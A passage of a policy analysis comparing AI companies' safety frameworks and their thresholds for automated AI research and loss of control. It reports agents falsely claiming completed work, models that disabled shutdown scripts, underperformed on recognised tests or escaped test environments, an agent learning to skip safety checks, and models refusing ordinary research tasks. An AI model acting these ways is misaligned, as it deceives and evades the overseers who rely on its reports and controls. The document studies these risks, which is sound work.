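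Honesty still matters for keeping control of automated research, because engineers who delegate work to a model depend on its reports. The company already has a better test for this. FalseClaimBench, an internal suite reported in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), checks whether an agent says it has made edits, run commands or fixed bugs when it hasn't. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8. About one in six of Grok 4.5's reports therefore contained something false, which is a serious error rate for an agent that debugs training runs. The Grok 4.6 card, published a month later, doesn't include the test.

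### What critics objected to, and how xAI replied

AI Lab Watch's main objection to the MASK limit is that a model with hidden goals would answer honestly in a test so that people would trust and deploy it. The test also measures the wrong kind of lying. A model that invents mammoths is being too obliging to whoever wrote its instructions, which has little to do with whether it would pursue aims of its own. If xAI trained its models to score well on MASK, the score would be even less meaningful. AI Lab Watch prefers methods that assume a model may be misaligned, such as close monitoring in use or audits for hidden goals.

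xAI conceded part of this in the framework itself. It wrote that a model may change its behaviour if it can recognise a test, and that it and its peers find realistic evaluations hard to build. It nevertheless kept a single benchmark as its criterion.

AI Lab Watch's strongest argument for a research threshold is in a footnote. For now, the best evidence that a misaligned model would do little damage is that models lack dangerous capabilities. If so, a company worried only about control still needs to know whether its model can do AI research, since that is one of the capabilities that would make misalignment dangerous. AI Lab Watch noted that xAI's evaluations of Grok 4 did not cover this capability, and that xAI did not specify whether "deployment" included internal use. xAI's draft had promised adequate safeguards before "broad internal or external deployment", but the company dropped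 those words in August.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) gave xAI more credit for setting quantitative thresholds, but found that its framework covered a narrow range of risks and did not explain how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards.

xAI has said very little in reply. It had not answered AI Lab Watch when the critique appeared in newsletter form, a week after its first publication. Nor did it answer questions about the missing safety report for Grok 4, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". The nearest thing to a defence came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. The December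 version, four months after AI Lab Watch's critique, left the MASK limit exactly as it was.

### The share of code that Grok writes

The first three versions do mention research automation once, in a list of information that xAI "may publish" for transparency. The item, "Internal AI usage", is the percentage of xAI's code or pull requests that its models generate, "or other potential metrics related to AI research and development automation". A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The next item is a survey of employees about important developments they expect in AI.

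These are sensible things to collect. METR's assessment of Anthropic also drew on employee surveys and internal records, and AI Lab Watch, which liked almost nothing else in the framework, called the plan to assess internal usage better than nothing. But xAI set no threshold for the figure. Even if models had written 95% of its code, the framework would not have required xAI to run another test, add a safeguard or tell anyone. xAI also reserved the right to protect its intellectual property by redacting whatever it published.

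The share of pull requests written by models would have been hard to interpret anyway. Suppose xAI's engineers wrote 1,000 pull requests a month before they had any help, and models now write 80% of the total. If the engineers still write 1,000 themselves, the company produces 5,000 a month, five times its old output. If the engineers now write only 200, the total is still 1,000. xAI would have had to publish the total alongside the share for readers to tell these cases apart. Even then, the total would be a rough measure of progress, because a pull request can be anything from a corrected typo to a new training method.

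### The June 2026 version

The newest known version took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) took its four risk domains from the European Union's code of practice. It removed both the MASK limit and the item on internal usage, and gave no reason for either removal.

Dropping MASK addresses the complaint that it was a bad criterion, but xAI did not replace it with another limit. It now says it works on loss of control through "scalable model oversight", training against deception and sycophancy, and testing agents in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). It names no benchmark or score. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, xAI reviews "risk tiers" that the framework mentions but doesn't describe. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, but outsiders can no longer do this for xAI's loss-of-control domain.

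xAI adopted the European code's heading of loss of control, but its account of the risk, unlike the code's, does not mention models that create or improve other models. The company has developed more detailed risk scenarios that are not in the published text, and one of them may cover faster research.

xAI also calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", wording that dates from August 2025. It argues that many of these scenarios assume abilities it already tracks as misuse risks, such as hacking skills that a model would need to copy itself to other servers or prevent a shutdown. This is the enabling-capability argument again, with hacking as the capability, and it works for a model that has to break out of somewhere, but not for one that helps to train its successor and already has the access it needs.

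The new text is somewhat better than the old on timing. xAI commits to a full assessment at least once a year, and says it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model or when a model's integration into xAI's own systems materially increases risk. The integration condition could apply to an in-house research agent, but xAI would not be obliged to run the evaluation.

### Research ability in the Grok model cards

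Two weeks after the June version of its framework took effect, xAI began publishing evidence on the automation of AI research, which the framework doesn't require. The Grok 4.5 card of July 2026 has a section on "R&D enablement", which tests whether the model can automate parts of training and evaluating "new versions of itself". Earlier cards had no such category. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) sorts its tests into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, and the capabilities that the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists for assessment are weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. A month before the Grok 4.5 card, the Future of Life Institute had criticised xAI for publishing no data on research automation.

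The main test, the SpaceXAI MTS Eval, has 29 tasks of the sort that the company's engineers do every day. They include finding out whether a model in training is cheating its reward function, auditing training data, debugging large training systems and writing new evaluations. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | Score on the MTS Eval |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 61.1% |
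| Grok 4.5 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.6% |

The score rises sharply from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, then by about one task from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. xAI ran all the models in its own agent software, which may favour Grok, and the reported suite leaves out tasks that need graphics processors. xAI gives no score for human engineers, so the 61.1% can't be converted into a share of an engineer's job. Still, the suite is closer to real research work than the public benchmarks Meta and Amazon rely on. xAI could turn it into a research threshold within weeks by adding a human baseline, choosing a threshold score and stating what it would do when a model reaches that score.

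SpaceXAI also reports asking an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that serves Grok's chat answers. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible optimizations, discarded those with no measurable overall gain, and opened seven pull requests. Three of them now run in production. Together they made prompt processing 3.1% faster and answer generation 1.5% faster. These gains are small, but an engineer would be pleased with them after an afternoon's work, and the company can run many such agents at once.

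Grok 4.5 also generated training examples for its successor, Grok 4.6, in science, software engineering and office work, and model-based checks screened out the problematic ones. Both practices are routine in the industry, but they are also an early form of the decline in human review that raises concerns about control.

xAI presents all this as progress. It expects better research ability to improve its models in other areas, "enabling further reinforcement of the model-training loop", and it counts AI research among the legitimate uses that its safeguards should not obstruct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of the 29 tasks in the MTS Eval, and GPT-5.5 refused one. The card mentions these refusals only in a note on how the two models' scores were calculated.

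For biology, by contrast, SpaceXAI states that Grok 4.6 scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, but the June framework contains no such numbers. The only ones xAI ever published for these tests were examples in the 2025 draft, which set a threshold of 15% for a test of practical virology. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on that test with its safeguards off. As AI Lab Watch noted, the draft may have meant the limit for models with safeguards on, so the comparison doesn't prove a breach, but readers can't verify the company's claim either.

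SpaceX released Grok 4.7, its most capable model so far, on 21 September 2026. The safety results Deutscher reports for it cover blocking malicious biology and hacking requests. The model also works with software that splits a large job among several agents, which run in parallel and verify each other's output. An engineer using it for research would have less checking to do and see less of the work.

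## Chinese signatories and the frameworks around them

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was one of the sixteen companies on the original list reproduced by AGORA. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with NVIDIA and Magic, according to MLex (2025). That makes twenty signatories in all, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are not among them.

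None of the three signatories seems to have published its own safety framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, and METR lists all three among the companies without a framework. Searches of the web, the news and research preprints in late 2026 found no framework that Zhipu or MiniMax had published in its own name. Those searches did not cover stock-exchange filings, company websites or the technical reports that accompany new models, any of which could contain one.

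Late signing doesn't explain the gap, because NVIDIA and Magic joined on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI and both published. Chance is a weak explanation too. Eight of the twenty signatories have no framework that METR counts. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among those eight is

(8 × 7 × 6) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 5%

Three companies are too few to prove much, but the figure is low enough to justify looking for reasons.

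Chinese organisations have written several documents that deal with the risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote a general framework with Concordia AI, and Zhipu co-wrote a companion to it. China's AI Industry Alliance collected voluntary commitments from companies, and TC260, a government standards committee, issues guidance every year.

| Document | Whom it binds | Research automation |
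|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025; version 2.0 in July 2026) | Nobody; Shanghai AI Laboratory uses it for its own tests | Tested as "uncontrolled AI R&D" |
| Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (November 2026) | Nobody; Zhipu helped to write it but does not promise in it to follow it | Not covered; loss of control left out of its list of risks |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments (renewed July 2025) | The companies that signed, voluntarily | General promises to look for severe threats |
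| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Nobody by law, though regulators can judge companies against it | Preface warns of self-improving AI |

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of uncontrolled research

The Shanghai framework sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. These lines divide models into three zones. Standard measures are enough in the green zone, while a developer needs extra safeguards and authorisation in the yellow zone. The red zone calls for measures such as restrictions on development and deployment.

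Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first round of tests in July 2025 as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It covered seven risk areas, including "uncontrolled AI R&D". No model crossed the yellow line for that risk or for hacking, and the laboratory considered both risks manageable "under current deployment conditions".

That was a reasonable result for mid-2025, but it is now badly out of date. If the length of task that leading models can complete has kept doubling every four months, it has grown nearly twentyfold in the seventeen months since. The phrase about deployment conditions also matters, because a model with access to a company's code and training cluster presents different risks from the same model in a chat window, and a laboratory that tests from outside usually can't see which of the two a developer is using.

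*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 of the test report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), takes a different approach to the same risk. It studies "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. For example, an agent that debugs training runs might save a note that skipping a slow safety check made a run finish sooner, and then skip the check every time. Its behaviour would have changed without anyone retraining the model.

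The frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would probably miss this, because their thresholds apply to a model and the model has not changed. Microsoft does repeat its deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, but someone would first have to notice the change. The Shanghai researchers' work is therefore useful to companies that worry about losing control. It doesn't help with the worry about speed, because they have not measured how much of a researcher's job an agent can do or how much it speeds up a laboratory.

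Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework followed in July 2026. According to the companion document by Tse and colleagues, the framework sets red lines for hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. The list has no separate entry for research automation. If version 2.0 still has a red line for it, that line probably falls under loss of control, where Meta also put it three months earlier.

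Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI45Lab *Publications* page lists the framework next to the reports of tests carried out under it. Open weights make this kind of outside testing much easier, because anyone with enough computing power can download a model, adapt it and examine its internal workings without asking the developer. METR, by contrast, needed Anthropic's cooperation for its assessment. But outside testers can't tell from the weights how fast the developer is progressing.

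Concordia AI also runs a platform for evaluating frontier models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### Zhipu's document on open weights

The guide that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026 is the closest thing to a safety framework from any Chinese signatory. Five of its eight listed contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Zhipu. It covers open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the frontier, and it gives advice to developers in general. It doesn't specify which tests Zhipu runs on its own models, or what score would make the company hold one back.

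Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks they identify because they see "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights makes it worse than a closed release would. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They also adopt the Shanghai framework's red lines, including the one for loss of control, and recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one. A developer who followed the guide would therefore have to observe a red line for loss of control without any guidance on how open release affects that risk.

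Their reasoning holds for a company's own research. A Zhipu engineer who asks a GLM model to write training code runs the same risk whether or not Zhipu later publishes the weights. The reasoning is less convincing for the whole field, because publishing a strong research assistant, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, lets other laboratories speed up too, and nobody can take the model back.

The guide lists this effect only as a benefit. "Facilitating AI research" is one of its four headings for the advantages of openness, and under it Tse and colleagues include cumulative progress by researchers with fewer resources. Most of that research is surely worthwhile, and some of it is safety research that needs access to the weights. But faster progress also gives testers less time, and Tse and colleagues don't weigh the benefits against the lost testing time.

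Another risk in the guide applies to research automation more directly than Tse and colleagues suggest. When many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application that uses it, and the developer can't force anyone to install a fix. If several laboratories used the same open model to write their training code or generate their training data, a flaw in it could pass into several new families of models at once.

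Two of the testing rules would improve most company frameworks. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced outsider could get a model to do by training it further, rather than what it does as released. For research automation, this would identify a coding model that is mediocre at experiments but would become good at them with a little more training. They also want developers to re-test the affected parts whenever the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or manner of release change materially. Connecting an existing model to a company's research systems would require a new test because it changes the model's tools and agent abilities.

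Like Microsoft, Tse and colleagues consider how much a release adds to existing tools, and they recommend lighter testing for models well below the frontier. They also ask developers to review the cumulative trend over successive releases, which Microsoft does not.

The thresholds are hard to apply, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed one. Tse and colleagues want a developer to make one overall judgement from four factors: the setting in which people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the damage. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. The same model could then be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. But published weights are available in both countries at once, and the guide doesn't specify which country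 should count.

### The delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more users got access, and Zhipu published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

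ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed Zhipu was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI works with Zhipu, so it has some interest in praising the decision, but the claim is modest and a single earlier case would refute it. Zhipu also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These systems protect people who use the model through Zhipu's own service, but anyone who runs the published weights can leave them out.

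The episode concerned hacking, and the delay applied to the public release of the weights, not to research use by Zhipu's own staff.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had argued a month earlier that security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the other signatories' frameworks, disagrees. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes SaferAI's Papadatos as saying that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. The article also mentions that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous model, to help defend itself during a breach. Both arguments concern misuse by outsiders and leave open what a laboratory should do about its own use of a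 model.

### The industry alliance's commitments

Many Chinese companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments have a domestic alternative in the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments, which closely resemble the Seoul text, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies promise to test their models adversarially for severe threats, to be open about what frontier models can and can't do, and to build internal security structures. A company could keep all of these promises without naming a level of risk it would refuse to accept. That matters a great deal for research automation, where the hard part is deciding in advance how much automation is too much.

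Companies renewed the Chinese commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the renewal. DeepSeek, one of China's most important developers, had therefore signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the renewed Chinese ones.

The alliance has since turned to AI agents, the systems that would do the work in an automated laboratory. Thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The same newsletter reports that the national emergency response team issued guidance on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, and that TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing it safely. This is practical security advice for people who run agents. It would help a laboratory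 stop an agent from leaking passwords, but it would not help the laboratory decide how much of its research to hand over to agents.

### The government's framework and self-improvement

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that version 2.0, from September 2025, showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. That version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Assessors choose a level based on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

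Version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026, when TC260 presented it at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. The committee calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction could escape human foresight and control.

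That sentence covers both worries about research automation, speed and control, and describes the acceleration as already under way. But TC260 attaches no measurement or limit to the warning, so a company could fully agree with it without changing its practices.

The body of the text is more concrete about how models misbehave. One of TC260's principles is to prevent agents from running out of control and to keep AI under human control at all times, through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The committee cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and entered real outside systems. An agent that did any of these things inside an AI laboratory would be doing so while working on the next model.

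TC260 also warns that if developers control the quality of AI-generated training data poorly, errors and existing biases can accumulate and make the model worse. SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to generate training examples for its successor, so companies already have to manage this risk of research automation. It might also stall a loop of models improving models.

The grading principles fit research automation less well. Version 3.0 keeps the three criteria of use, intelligence and scale. A research agent that two hundred engineers use inside one company would rate high on intelligence but very low on scale, far below a chatbot that has a hundred million users and can do no research.

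TC260's framework is voluntary guidance. In an interview with 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler against which regulators can measure companies, and said that companies which follow it voluntarily will earn more trust from users. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. Chinese companies therefore have a practical reason to read the framework closely, and a new edition could turn a warning into an expectation within a year.

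Whether Chinese leaders care much about self-improving AI is less clear. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. President Xi Jinping made his first known mention of AI loss of control at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, but contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. By September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered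 the risk unlikely in the near term.

### Why the Chinese signatories have not published

The best-supported explanation is that Chinese companies treat safety as compliance with state rules, and the state has not asked for frameworks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects observations from the July conference. Graylin found that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as an obligation to the regulator rather than a research priority of their own, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Regulators mainly cared about information security and whether AI-generated content followed state rules. Companies already found the rules burdensome, so they are unlikely to volunteer for more.

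This evidence comes from conversations at one conference, and the people who spoke to Graylin may not work on safety. But it fits the record, in which Zhipu wrote about open weights, which its government and its critics both raise, and left out loss of control, which its regulator has only recently begun to discuss. Triolo also describes a growing network of specialised safety and evaluation institutions in China. If outside institutions do the testing, a company may see little reason to write its own testing rules.

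A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and several argued that American export restrictions left laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing. They also wanted the restrictions lifted, which gave them a reason to say this. A company short of chips may plausibly run fewer evaluations, but writing a framework takes staff time and hardly any computing power, and Magic, a small start-up, wrote one.

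A Chinese laboratory short of computing power might also reasonably expect research automation to reach it later, because faster coding speeds up research less when experiments have to wait for chips. It could argue, as companies behind the frontier usually do, that the Seoul commitments don't cover its models. That argument is getting harder for Zhipu to make, after it said publicly that GLM-5.3 was too good at hacking to release on schedule.

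There is little direct evidence that publication is rare because nobody in China demands it, though the think tank's low ranking of loss of control and the regulators' focus on content are both consistent with weak demand. Graylin also reports that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, since customers at home pay little for text models. If foreign customers start asking for a framework, companies like Zhipu and MiniMax will have a commercial reason to write one.

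Publishing weights explains the form of Zhipu's document better than it explains the absence of others. Most frameworks assume that the developer can limit access, monitor use or withdraw a model, and Tse and colleagues spend much of their guide on what to do when none of that is possible. A company that publishes its weights can't simply copy OpenAI's framework, but it can still write its own, as Meta did before it released Muse Spark Open. A threshold for research automation would apply mostly before release, while the developer still controls the model.

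The open release of Chinese models may also not last. Graylin reports that laboratory leaders felt no government pressure to close their models, even as the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the most capable ones. China had introduced new AI export controls by late October, though Concordia AI judged in its newsletter that they would not end open-weight releases. If the strongest Chinese models stayed inside their companies, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other outside testers would lose their easiest way to examine them, and the companies' own rules for internal use would matter much more.

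## What each framework requires once the threshold is reached

Under the Seoul commitments, a signatory that cannot keep a model's risk below its threshold should not develop or deploy the model. In December 2025, METR reviewed the twelve published frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
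|---|---|
| Both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

METR counted generously. It credited NVIDIA for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though NVIDIA doesn't say what would make a pause necessary. It credited Naver for allowing that "in theory" there may be systems the company should not deploy. It credited Google DeepMind under both headings for one passage, which gives examples of when the company will consider a risk acceptable but never mentions stopping. G42's clause is much firmer, since G42 must pause further work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level the model needs. But the levels follow from G42's thresholds for biology and hacking, so the clause doesn't apply to AI research.

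Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments to halt development and gave no company more than 50%. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the top score, but METR found no condition for halting development at xAI. Microsoft scored 25% or less, even though it has the plainest sentence about pausing. Stelling and colleagues credited xAI for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, which describes incident response and has little to do with when to stop training. A government would struggle to enforce commitments to stop if two careful teams can disagree this much about which companies have made them.

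The next table gives the most recent known wording for the five companies this comparison focuses on.

| Company | Operative words | Who decides | Safeguard specific to research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "will not deploy" until safeguards are in place | Senior leadership | None |
| Microsoft | "will pause development and deployment" if it cannot mitigate a risk | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | None |
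| Magic | "delaying or pausing development in the worst case" | Little detail | None |
| xAI | "will only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable | Nobody named | None |
| Meta | "Develop with Mitigations"; "Deploy with mitigations" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Plans to track how automated research affects the pace of progress |

### Amazon and Microsoft

When a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", and Amazon tests whether they work. If they don't, it will not deploy the model until it has found better ones. Elsewhere in the framework, Amazon makes clear that it means public deployment. In a report to the OECD, Amazon likewise promises safeguards "before deploying any model that reaches these thresholds", but it makes no promise about development.

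Amazon designs its safety measures to stop people from drawing out a model's dangerous abilities after release. It filters training data, trains the model to behave safely, screens requests and answers, and makes the model resistant to retraining by customers. Its example of adequate protection is "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". Amazon could therefore satisfy its rule on research automation by releasing a version that refuses to help outsiders with AI research, while its own staff kept using the full version to speed up their work.

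Amazon's framework doesn't mention applying its employee security rules to AI agents, but doing so would give the company one of the more detailed sets of controls on automated research in the industry. Under these rules, staff get only the access their jobs require, and sensitive operations can require two people. Monitoring systems look for unusual patterns in what each person opens. Amazon wrote the rules to stop thieves and disloyal employees, but an AI agent that edits training code is in much the same position as an employee with access to sensitive systems.

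Microsoft has a longer procedure. A model that it rates High or Critical goes through further review, gets security and safety measures, and must then be rated Low or Medium in a second assessment. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Microsoft kept this wording when it revised the framework in February 2026. The wording has no qualifiers such as "may" or "as appropriate", and like the Seoul promise it covers both development and deployment.

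The second assessment is hard to apply to autonomy. For weapons, a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can fairly get a lower rating, because the people Microsoft worries about can no longer get its help. But a model is rated Critical for autonomy because it can run a whole research programme, and it would be rated Medium only if it needed a person to step in when complex errors arise. Microsoft could probably change the rating only by making the model worse or having it refuse AI research altogether. Read literally, the rule therefore forbids deploying such a model. Microsoft probably didn't intend that, and its executives would be under great pressure to interpret the rule more loosely once they had such a model.

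The safety measures that Microsoft lists (refusals, guidance for customers, monitoring for abuse, and gradual release) don't help much either. Its security rules for High models limit access to the weights "other than for core research and for safety and security teams", so the researchers who would use a model to build its successor keep their access. The rules it expects for Critical models are stricter, with tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how much data can leave the network. Those data limits would hamper a model trying to copy itself out as much as they would hamper a thief, so they are also a partial safeguard against loss of control.

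### Magic and xAI

Magic has two clauses about stopping, both quoted by METR. If a model passes the benchmark trigger before the company has written its dangerous-capability tests, Magic will "halt further model development" until the tests are ready. This clause is unusually good because Magic cannot gain time by being slow to write the tests. Under the second clause, if a risk passes what Magic calls a red line, the company adopts safety measures, which "in the worst case" include delaying or pausing development until it has reduced or contained the dangerous ability.

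Magic's two examples of deployment measures are refusals and monitoring of the model's output. Magic adds that automated detection "may also apply for internal usage within Magic". That is only a possibility, but few frameworks mention monitoring a model while the company's own staff use it. METR didn't count Magic as having a condition for halting deployment, which seems a little harsh, since Magic requires its safeguards to be in place before it makes a model widely available.

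xAI's clause of June 2026 covers more ground than any other. The company will proceed with development, with "the making available on the market, and/or the use of the model" only if it finds the risks acceptable. The sentence is almost word for word from the European Union's Code of Practice. It closes the gap that METR found in the earlier version, which had no condition for halting development, and it covers use as well as release.

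The surrounding text partly weakens this. xAI runs the evaluations behind the decision before a model's "wider deployment" and requires them for public release, so an engineer could use a new model for some time before anyone had assessed it. The steps xAI lists for dealing with an unacceptable risk are all optional. It may limit features to trusted parties, give different users different controls, or reassess the risk. The first two concern customers, and the reassessment could go on indefinitely.

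xAI also doesn't publish the level of risk it would refuse, and no result from its tests for loss of control, the domain where research automation would fall, would oblige it to stop.

### Meta's change from "Stop"

In its first framework, as quoted by METR, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Meta labeled the measures at the two upper levels "Stop development" and "Do not release". In April 2026 it replaced these labels with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". According to the change log, "All thresholds now permit proceeding with sufficient mitigations".

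Critics can fairly call this a retreat. Meta's default used to be to stop development unless someone inside the company made the case for continuing, but under the new labels continuing is the expected outcome. In the table of thresholds, development at the critical level may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta doesn't define there. At the same level, Meta protects the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it doesn't apply at the less dangerous high level. Meta also promises that its change log will justify each modification, but the entry on "Stop" gives the new wording without a reason.

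Meta's old text already let it proceed once it had safeguards. At the critical level, Meta would pause while it looked for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found none, it would not develop the model further "until such a time as adequate mitigations have been identified". At the high level, it would reduce the risk to moderate. The new text is stricter about when a pause ends, because Meta must have defined, implemented and validated the safeguards, not just identified them. According to the explanation that follows the table, it must also reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

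A model also reaches the critical level, and so triggers the clause, more easily now that Meta has dropped "uniquely enable" as its main test. Stelling and colleagues criticised that condition when they gave Meta 50%. Meta has given the clause a milder label as well.

The change also brings Meta closer to how the industry describes these frameworks. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up to work on safety, describes two thresholds that work in sequence. A company first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without more safeguards, then whether the risk is acceptable for training or deployment. Meta's old label combined the two questions, and the new ones separate them. When it announced the framework, Meta called it "significantly updated and more rigorous".

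For weapons and cyberattacks, the two readings seem about equally strong, and the answer depends on how strictly Meta interprets "acceptable". For research automation, the change is an improvement because Meta's first framework had no threshold for it, so "Stop" never applied, and a conditional rule is better than none. The critics' point will still matter when Meta has to use the rule, because a "Stop" label would help a worried employee argue against a release much more than "Develop with Mitigations" would.

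### Why a gate at public release comes too late

Suppose a company trains a model in January that can do all of the company's research, and plans to release it in July. If the model makes research five times as fast, the company will make as much progress before the release gate applies as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. By then the model will be out of date, and a model one or two generations newer will be doing the research. The gate also never applies if the company decides not to release the model.

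A release gate helps somewhat, because a released model would let rivals speed up their research too. But a company whose only gate is at release has no rule for the period before release, when the speed-up starts.

Only some frameworks cover the period when a model is used only internally. Meta's does so most clearly, because it counts use by its own staff as deployment. However, it warns that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment, and it explicitly limits its ban on unprotected models to external deployment for chemical and biological risks, though not for loss of control. xAI's clause covers "use". OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, applies to significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if they substantially advance what its systems can do. Microsoft doesn't define deployment, but its pause covers development as well. G42 wrote its deployment levels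 for products that it deploys externally, and Amazon's rule applies to public release.

Most companies promise to pause development of the model that crossed the threshold, which leaves a gap when the risk is research automation. That model may already be finished, and the danger lies in what it is building. G42 would pause "further capabilities development of the model", and Meta's old text had the same limit. Neither wording clearly stops a company from using a finished model to train a different one. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not yet secure a model to the required standard, it would not train models of "comparable or greater capabilities" until it could. That rule applied only when security fell short, so a company with well-guarded weights could have continued, and Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral pause commitments. Microsoft's wording does not specify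 a particular model, so it can cover the successor.

### Safeguards against thieves and customers

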